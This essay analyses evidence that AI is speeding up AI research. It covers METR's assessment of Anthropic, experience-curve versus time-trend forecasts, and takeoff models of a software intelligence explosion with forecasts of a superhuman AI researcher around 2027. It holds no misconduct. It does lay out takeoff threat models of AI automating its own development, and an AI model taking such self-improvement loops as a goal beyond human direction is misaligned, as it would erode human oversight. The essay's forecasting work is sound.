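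A second problem is that multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizons would have grown unusually fast between 2 and 30 minutes even if research was progressing at a constant rate. This can't explain the later rise from 5 hours to 12, because above 30 minutes difficulty increases about as steadily as METR assumes.

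*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests in November 2026 to include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential progress on some abilities but weak results on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time trend fitted to tasks with checkable answers may therefore be a poor forecast of the parts of research that depend on judgement.

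### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a break caused by AI's own contribution to research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

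*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. But METR learned when each of these models had become available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public ones.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

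The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean part of the later rise was not real progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide. A third possibility is that progress at other companies had already sped up before October 2025, which would make the earlier period a faster baseline for the industry than for Anthropic.

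METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

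Anthropic's own figures were similar. According to Brinsa, the public version of its August risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied 1.97. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic both relied on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

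The redactions remove the evidence needed to test the experience curve. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence that METR saw but could not describe. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Publishing everything might still not settle the matter, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations".

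Bot Mutiny also reports two complications in how METR did the work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between safety and capabilities research. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

Much of the debate concerns Claude Mythos, a family of larger models that Anthropic introduced in 2026. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several reasons why Mythos might have been ahead of the trend. It could have been a fluke, Anthropic could have been catching up after falling behind on ECI, or the company could have increased training computation by an unusually large amount. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five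 times as large. An increase like that brings future progress forward but is hard to repeat.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. With only the public models, one could still argue for that explanation. Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

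But there may have been both a jump and a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, made it 1.69 times the old one. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump raises the score once, while a steeper slope adds to it every year. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, but also thinks the whole pattern could be noise.

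Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher's favoured interpretation appears in the published version only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

The most serious challenge comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The industry's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but almost entirely because of OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's ECI scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they began rising about twice as fast. Each company has doubled its pace once, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later.

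This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, and its finding of a smaller acceleration across all developers. It conflicts with METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration today, but outsiders can't check that guess. Public scores alone don't show which explanation is right, because they record how fast the models improved and not what the researchers were doing.

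### What each rule would have predicted

Suppose someone in October 2025 had used both the effort-based and time-based rules to forecast Anthropic's progress over the next year. dprkay puts the new AECI slope at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old slope was about 15. The time-based rule would have predicted another 15 points, regardless of research effort.

An experience curve needs more assumptions. Say that training computation and software had each produced half of the earlier progress, and that computation kept growing at its old rate. Say also that cumulative effort had tripled each year, which is what Cunningham and colleagues assume for effort. Software had then been gaining r × log(3) a year, where r is the returns to research. In the new year it gains r times the logarithm of however much cumulative effort grows. The exponent r cancels when we compare the two:

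pace relative to before = 1/2 + 1/2 × log(growth of cumulative effort) / log(3)

If the company starts with 100 units of cumulative effort, it would normally add 200 in the next year. If AI triples the added effort to 600, cumulative effort grows sevenfold instead of threefold.

| Effect of AI on the year's effort | Growth of cumulative effort | Overall pace relative to before | AECI points gained in the year |
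|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 1.0 | 15 |
| Doubles it | 5× | 1.2 | 19 |
| Triples it | 7× | 1.4 | 21 |
| Multiplies it by 5 | 11× | 1.6 | 24 |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 21× | 1.9 | 29 |

A forecaster can therefore test whether effort drives progress without knowing r, which has proved hard to estimate in studies of AI software. (If λ is below 1, each extra unit of effort counts for less and the predicted pace is lower.) But the forecaster does need the growth of effort, which Anthropic has not published.

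With METR's estimate of 1.9, the experience curve is right only if AI multiplied the year's research effort by about ten. With the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, a tripling is enough. The time trend is wrong in both cases, though it would be nearly right with 1.1, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates.

OpenAI's count of agent workdays gives a rough idea of the increase in effort. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, 3.1 agent workdays for every human one would multiply labour by 4.1. If labour accounts for between a third and a half of research effort, total effort rises 1.6- to 2-fold. The curve predicts a pace only 1.15 to 1.24 times the old one, even if agents had worked that much all year. To explain a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI would have to add far more at Anthropic than this count implies, or much of the acceleration would need another cause. Kwa's analysis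 of Anthropic's code output supports an uplift of more than 2, but that is a lower limit for coding agents and is little evidence for or against a factor of ten.

Such forecasts were also too low when made in advance. In Lifland and colleagues' model, AI adds to research effort, which drives progress. Less than three months before METR's report, even the model's most aggressive version gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These forecasts got the direction right, unlike a plain time trend, but badly underestimated the size of the speed-up.

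The shape of the rise would also help distinguish the rules. If AI suddenly raised effort to three times the normal level and kept it at that multiple, the experience curve would add about 3 points to the time trend's forecast within three months, but only about 3 more over the rest of the year. METR instead fits a single steeper line, and Cotra points out that AI's contribution would have to keep growing to produce a steady line. But a bend of this size would be hard to see, because the graph has few models and large error bars, and dprkay notes that two versions of what is probably the same model can differ by 1.6 points or more.

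Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better models provide more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. If progress is faster, at least one link must be stronger than Davidson had thought. If AI did not supply much extra labour, then each unit of effort must now produce more progress, for example because reinforcement learning opened up easier improvements. That would mean r has risen and the experience curve needs refitting, just as the time trend did.

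AI has apparently doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in training computation. According to Davidson, this also counts against the strongest claims about the need for computation, such as some economists' expectation that extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. This evidence is weaker if the late-2025 break came mainly from reinforcement learning, and a shortage of computation could still slow progress later.

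### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmark scores may exaggerate the progress that matters for research. The tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents are closer than any public test to the work a forecaster cares about. Among tasks of two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help doubled from an estimated 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's own figures.

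Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with benchmark-based forecasts. Naam converts models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and gets about 27 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. The horizons Naam derives from OpenAI's and Google's internal data are only about 12 and 9 minutes, so the benchmark-based horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. The original AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of rapid takeoff, was too high by factors of 111 and 114.

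A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmarks but grow at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied or AI 2027 predicted.

Critics have raised three objections, which Naam discusses:

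- **ECI may be the wrong measure.** This could explain part of the gap. Converting ECI to a time horizon extends a noisy relationship to tasks longer than METR can measure well.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.** Naam has little Anthropic data, because the company publishes less about its internal use of AI. But a lead for Anthropic can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare each company's model with itself.
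- **Some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.** OpenAI's agents go from 80% success at about 12 minutes to 46% at two to four hours, a fall of roughly nine percentage points each time the task doubles in length. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible regardless of length, leaving them out would roughly double the 80% horizon. That is far too little to close a 33-fold gap.

A bigger problem for Naam's claim about growth is that researchers probably give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Four months is also a short period, and the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed doubled between March and October. So the internal data are strong evidence that benchmarks overstate what agents can do unaided, but weaker evidence that progress in real work is slow.

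Naam and METR could both be right because they measure different things. METR estimates how fast models improve at well-specified tasks, while Naam estimates how long a task agents can reliably finish on their own. An agent that fails a fifth of 12-minute tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if they notice the failures quickly. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor on METR's update. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he thinks a full understanding needs much more work.

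### How to run a head-to-head test

No published hindcast seems to compare an experience curve with a time trend on AI's own record. Epoch AI's study comes closest, but all eight of its curves depend only on time. METR's assessment compares Anthropic's recent pace with its past pace but doesn't test whether a measure of effort would have predicted the change.

Someone could run a basic version with public data:

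1. Take the ECI scores of each leading company's models, which go back to March 2022, and subtract the effect of training computation using Cunningham and colleagues' formula. Where a company keeps its training computation secret, use a range of estimates.
2. Build several series for cumulative research effort from staff numbers, spending on computation and AI labour. AI labour can start near zero in 2024. For 2026, try values that double, triple and multiply total effort by ten. Repeat everything with different amounts of research from before 2022.
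3. Fit two formulas to the remaining software score y, using only data up to the cutoff. The time trend is y = a + b·t, and the experience curve is y = a + b·ln Q, where Q is cumulative effort. Each has two constants to estimate, so neither gets an advantage from being more flexible.
4. Forecast the next 3, 6 and 12 months and compare the errors. Use June 2024 as one cutoff, to include the arrival of reasoning models, and October 2025 as another.
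5. Run the experience curve twice, once with the effort that companies actually put in and once with a forecast of effort from the cutoff date.

The last step uses actual effort to test whether effort drives progress, as in the industrial hindcasts, and forecast effort to test whether the curve would have helped anyone at the time. In October 2025, a forecaster who extrapolated the growth of staff and computation would have got nearly the same answer from the effort-based and time-based rules. To do better, they would have needed to foresee the jump in AI labour.

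The basic version would probably be inconclusive for now, because estimates of AI labour vary so widely that one of them is likely to fit any outcome. It could still rule out some combinations. For example, an experience curve might match Anthropic's scores only if AI had multiplied effort by ten. If the company later published figures showing that AI had only doubled effort, then effort could not explain the acceleration.

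Comparing companies would be more informative than fitting one line to the industry. If effort drives progress, each company should speed up after its own jump in effort, with a delay for training the next models. OpenAI is a good test case because its progress sped up with reasoning models in 2024, but its agents began to work more than its people only in the summer of 2026. A time trend fitted to its scores since 2024 predicts no change in pace in 2027, and so does nostalgebraist's explanation, unless OpenAI finds another training method. An experience curve predicts a second acceleration, whose size depends on how much the agents' work is worth.

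## Turning the fitted curve into a takeoff speed

Forecasting from a fitted r also requires an assumption about how research effort will change over time. In the simplest case, AI raises effort once and then stops getting better at research. In a takeoff, better software keeps adding research effort, which produces still better software.

### A single jump in effort

Suppose research effort has tripled every year and r is 1, so software efficiency has tripled every year too. Then AI suddenly multiplies effort by ten. Effort, which here includes experiments as well as labour, keeps tripling each year from its new level. If cumulative effort was 1 at the time of the jump, then t years later it is

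cumulative effort = 1 + 10 × (3^t − 1)

Without AI it would have been 3^t. Because r is 1, efficiency grows by the same factor as cumulative effort.

| Time since the jump | Pace relative to before | Efficiency with AI | Efficiency without AI | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| 1 month | 5.6× | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8× |
| 3 months | 3.2× | 4.2 | 1.3 | 3.2× |
| 6 months | 2.1× | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4.8× |
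| 1 year | 1.4× | 21 | 3 | 7× |
| 2 years | 1.1× | 81 | 9 | 9× |

The pace falls quickly because accumulated work grows so fast. In the first month after the jump, researchers do about as much work as in all the time before it. The lead eventually settles at tenfold. A time trend predicts that the yearly tripling continues unchanged.

A tenfold lead equals 2.1 years of ordinary software progress, and 1.8 of those years are gained in the first twelve months. With a different r, the lead would be 10^r but would still equal 2.1 years of progress, because the old trend's pace would also change in proportion to r. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1, progress starts at only 3.2 times the old pace and slows to 1.7 times the old pace after a year.

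### When better software supplies the effort

Now suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. It can run more AI researchers only by making each one cheaper to run, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles research effort. With λ equal to 1, the loop works like this:

1. Effort per year is proportional to efficiency, A.
2. The experience curve makes A proportional to C^r, where C is cumulative effort.
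3. C therefore grows each year by an amount proportional to C^r, which is a percentage growth rate proportional to C^(r−1).

If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as C rises, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows. In all three cases, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

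| r | Learning rate | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 20% | 4, 17, 74, 319 | More than 200,000 years |
| 0.75 | 41% | 4, 5.0, 6.3, 8.0 | 12 years |
| 1 | 50% | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 | 65% | 4, 3.2, 2.5, 2.0 | 17 months |
| 2 | 75% | 4, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4 | 13 months |

With r at 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within the first 14 months, so it must stop holding before then. A lower λ leaves the threshold at 1 but makes the change in pace more gradual. With r at 2 and λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last instead of 29% less.

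An r of 1 corresponds to a learning rate of 50%, which is high by industrial standards. Aircraft and solar panels had rates of around 20%. Lafond and colleagues estimated rates of 38% for DRAM, 44% for transistors and 47% for hard disks. Their only estimate above 50% was for milk, and it is implausible. For the American economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that β was 3.1 between 1930 and 2015. With λ at 1, that gives an r of 0.32, or a learning rate of about 20%, the same as the aircraft makers' "Eighty Per Cent Curve".

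However, the industrial rates measure experience by production, while a feedback loop in AI research depends on research effort. When experience is measured by research effort, the exponent for transistors is about 5, far above the threshold. The comparison therefore shows that 50% is a high rate for manufacturing, but not that research can't reach it. Most estimates of r for AI software are between 1 and 2.

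### Smarter researchers and scarce experiments

The threshold of 1 rests on two assumptions that are not quite true: that a company uses efficiency gains to run more copies of the same AI researcher, and that researchers are all it needs.

A company can also use better software to train a smarter model. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, compares this with running more copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a twofold gain in training efficiency, used this way, is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2, so doubling efficiency quadruples effective labour and the threshold falls to an r of 0.5.

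The need for experiments works in the other direction. If labour makes up half of research effort and the chips for experiments stay fixed, doubling labour raises total effort by only 41%, and the threshold rises to 2. Together, the two adjustments give this condition for acceleration:

r × s × w > 1

where s is the number of doublings of effective labour per doubling of efficiency, and w is labour's share of research effort.

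| Doubling efficiency multiplies labour by | Labour's share of effort | r needed | Learning rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | All | 0.5 | 29% |
| 2 | Half | 2 | 75% |
| 4 | Half | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | One third | 1.5 | 65% |

With Forethought's value for s and a labour share of one half, the adjustments happen to cancel exactly. Other reasonable values could put the threshold anywhere from 0.5 to 2, and most estimates of r fall inside that range.

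The condition also assumes that more labour can always make up for missing experiments, although each further missing experiment takes more labour to replace. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

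Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar product but measure AI's ability in ECI points. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. To estimate how close the industry was, they used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview and assumed an uplift factor of about 1 for the Claude model of February 2025. The two models are 16 points apart, so effort rises by about 9% per point, which gives the loop 56% of the required strength. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, and if labour is half of total effort, the gain is about 4% per point, or 28% of the required strength.

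They expect the gain per point to keep rising, because a point matters more once models can do real research. But the gain could also fall again. If AI improves only one of two processes that each use half of a training run's computation, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

Tadepalli objects to treating smarter researchers and more researchers as interchangeable. In the usual equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and needs progress on both fronts:

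- **Efficiency** determines how much AI labour the chips supply. Without growth in efficiency, automating more tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly.
- **Capability** determines the share of tasks AI can do. Without growth in capability, the remaining human tasks hold everything up.

Under Tadepalli's assumptions, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower one. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.2 for capability. An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency has the lower r in 80% of them. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens 85% of the time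 in the fifth with the fastest. Including the need for experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out, would lower these chances.

### From a threshold to a speed

Knowing that progress accelerates says little about how fast it gets. Forethought's model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour on the same chips. The model then needs four numbers:

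1. **The initial speed-up.** A simple formula gives 15-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate work and share the same chips, while thinking 30 times as fast contributes 5.5. Surveys of researchers imply figures of 10 to 28. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8.
2. **The returns to research.** The median is 1.2 and the range 0.4 to 3.6. These values already include adjustments for smarter AI and scarce experiments, so the threshold is 1.
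3. **The effect of more labour at any one moment.** In the median case, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23%.
4. **The distance to the best possible software.** Forethought's range is 6 to 16 factors of ten. A person learns a lifetime's knowledge with roughly 10^24 operations, perhaps ten thousand times fewer than it would take to train such an AI, and better data and learning methods might allow far greater efficiency than the brain's. Davidson and Houlden admit that this involves a lot of guesswork.

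Across many simulations, the chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress in one year is about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years' worth is about 20%. These figures refer to overall progress. Half of that used to come from more computation, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers.

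In the median case, nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump. An eightfold speed-up cuts the time software takes to double in efficiency from three months to 11 days. With r at 1.2, each further doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Feedback mainly prevents the collapse in pace that follows a one-time jump in effort. As the software approaches its limits, r falls, and progress starts to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

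Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate how much progress would speed up without such a limit. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With λ at 1, that speedup requires a 130-fold gain in software efficiency if r is 1.9, but a millionfold gain if r is 1.2. A millionfold gain would reach the lowest of the limits that Forethought considers plausible, so the estimate is much more believable for the higher value of r.

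### Research that has to happen in sequence

Many AI researchers working in parallel achieve less than fewer researchers doing the same total labour at higher speed, as Forethought's factors of 2.8 and 5.5 illustrate. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary laboratory with the same total computation as today's, but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should also expect a large, fast automated workforce to make much more. The argument is useful against the view that only computation matters. However, the two effects need not be equal, because with diminishing returns, losing nine tenths of the researchers slows progress more than having ten times as many speeds it up.

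Diminishing returns may also get worse as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI researchers might share out the easily divided tasks first, leaving work that is harder to divide. λ would then fall over time, so a value fitted to human teams would be too high. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technology writer Naam also doubts that large swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains.

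Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how much research effort current tools can absorb. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools for dividing and recombining work raise the limit. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes:

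- If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual threshold for r still applies.
- If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Nobody has measured how fast the tools improve. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He also expects a large one-time gain when AI replaces people, because copies of a model can share code and notes without years of training.

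*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) focuses on what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. In the continuous equation behind the earlier table, efficiency reaches infinity by a definite date if r is above 1. This can't happen if each generation takes a fixed time, however large the improvements are, because only finitely many generations fit before any date. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each generation took three months and squared the efficiency of the last, an efficiency of 10 would rise to 100 million in nine months. Efficiency could reach infinity only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

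Few forecasters expect growth to become literally infinite, so the generation time matters more as a lower limit on how long a takeoff lasts. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If superintelligence were four full runs of that length away, it would take at least a year, whatever the value of r. Companies could shorten this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by using some of their efficiency gains to train faster. Forethought included faster training in a version of its takeoff model, and its broad conclusion did not change.

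### Feedback through chips and money

Holding chips fixed isolates the software loop, but it underestimates the pace if AI also speeds up chip design or earns the money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others, plus an economy in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the combined feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

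Such a small contribution elsewhere could matter because the strengths of the software and economic loops add up in Cunningham and colleagues' extended model. A software loop with 60% of the strength needed for explosive growth would be enough if the economic loops supplied the other 40%. But the economic loops are slower, since companies have to build factories and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A result of six years is compatible with Forethought's much faster scenarios because it describes a different route to explosive growth.

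### How much labour a doubled pace requires

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled gives forecasters a way to work backwards to the effect of AI on researchers. Cotra does this in three steps:

1. Training computation has not sped up, so software must account for all of the acceleration. If each used to supply half of overall progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it AI caused, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
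2. Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. After several months, Cotra guesses that it is about 10.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits well, though such self-reports have often been too high.

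The experience curve gives a number for the third step. Suppose total effort was tripling each year before AI, λ is 1, and software then improves x times as fast as before. To sustain that pace for t years, AI has to multiply total effort by x × 3^((x−1)t), whatever the returns to research, and labour by the square of that.

| Software pace relative to before | Labour uplift needed at once | After 5 months | After a year |
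|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 10× | 36× |
| 2.5× | 6× | 25× | 170× |
| 3× | 9× | 56× | 730× |

Cotra's tenfold uplift therefore fits a doubling of software progress that began about five months earlier, but not a tripling that has lasted a year, which would need an uplift that nobody at Anthropic has reported. Either AI's contribution is recent and smaller than the top of Cotra's range, or something else helped, such as new training methods that made improvements easier to find. METR thinks other factors influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025, which is consistent with both explanations.

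The table also shows that maintaining even a doubled pace requires the uplift to grow ninefold a year, on top of the normal growth in staff and chips. Cotra considers it a reasonable default that researchers will speed up more and more as models improve, and says a naive extrapolation would then bring superintelligence within a year. If the uplift stopped growing, the pace would fall back within months, according to the curve.

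### Why forecasts range from 2027 to much later

Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier after METR's report. They focus on when AI will reach what they call a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

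They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste, or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each ECI point, rising in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
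| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these are time trends. The extrapolations of research taste, automation and reported uplift all leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates depend on the recent pace continuing. Those dates could be too early if the pace falls back, as it does after a single jump, or too late if automation increases it.

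The February date includes feedback, but it comes from the few simulations that produced an acceleration that large by November 2026. Keeping only those runs assumes that the model was right and its typical settings were wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later. They are still investigating why their model did not predict the speed-up.

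Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects very rapid progress but thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relies on Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the gain in research effort from each ECI point can be calculated as

gain per point = γ × AI labour's share of research spending

where γ, the value of a better model compared with more copies of it, is between 0.15 and 0.3. If AI labour makes up 10% of spending, the gain is 1.5–3% per point. The loop needs 15%, so it is 5 to 10 times too weak, the same as Naam's figure.

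This calculation depends heavily on AI labour's share of spending, which companies do not publish and which is probably rising fast. The loop would reach the 15% threshold at a 50% share with the higher value of γ, but only at a 100% share with the lower value. Naam wrote in September, before METR's report, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

METR's finding does not refute Naam by itself, because progress can double even if the loop is not self-sustaining. Suppose AI raised labour tenfold, as Cotra estimates, over a year in which Anthropic's AECI rose by about 29 points. Labour then grew by about 8% per point, and total effort by about 4% if labour makes up half of it. The loop would have roughly a quarter of the strength it needs to sustain itself if r is 1, and half if r is 2. (AECI and ECI may not have exactly the same scale.) Part of the uplift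 came from running more agents on more chips, which a loop with fixed chips could not do. But an average over the year hides any recent increase in the gain per point.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast can be right even if Naam is right about how strong the loop is now. A superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 through fast progress that still depends on new chips and staff. AI could then supply nearly all research labour, which would make the loop much stronger. The two sides disagree mostly about how quickly AI's share of the work will rise and how that rise will affect the pace of progress.

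### Would smarter researchers change the slope?

All of these models keep the basic curve fixed even as the researchers become superhuman. Forecasters of industrial growth have argued about whether a fixed curve makes sense for robots that build more robots, and the same arguments apply to research.

One view is that intelligence only moves a producer along the curve. If a superhuman engineer learns ten times as much from each robot, costs drop as if production had suddenly risen tenfold. With a learning rate of 20%, this roughly halves the cost once. After that, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as before. A steeper slope would require the engineer's advantage to keep growing. To double the exponent, the engineer would have to learn as much from a thousandfold increase in experience as a person learns from a millionfold increase, and it is hard to see why the advantage would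 grow that much.

The opposing view is that the gap widens when the weaker learner gets stuck. A group of ten-year-olds running a car factory might never produce a working car, however many they tried to build. An engineer who understands the strength of materials can design a safe bridge without first building many that collapse. The scientific method made later trial and error far more productive in many fields, and superhuman researchers might invent something comparable. The effect could be one huge jump or a long series of gains that looks like a steeper curve.

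Muth's search model helps separate these possibilities. A researcher who can reject nine out of ten bad ideas without testing them gets ten times as many useful trials, but the slope stays the same. The slope depends on how quickly good ideas become scarce and, in McNerney and colleagues' version, on how many parts of a design each change affects. If smarter researchers made the parts more independent, so that each change affected two parts instead of three, the learning rate would rise from 21% to 29%.

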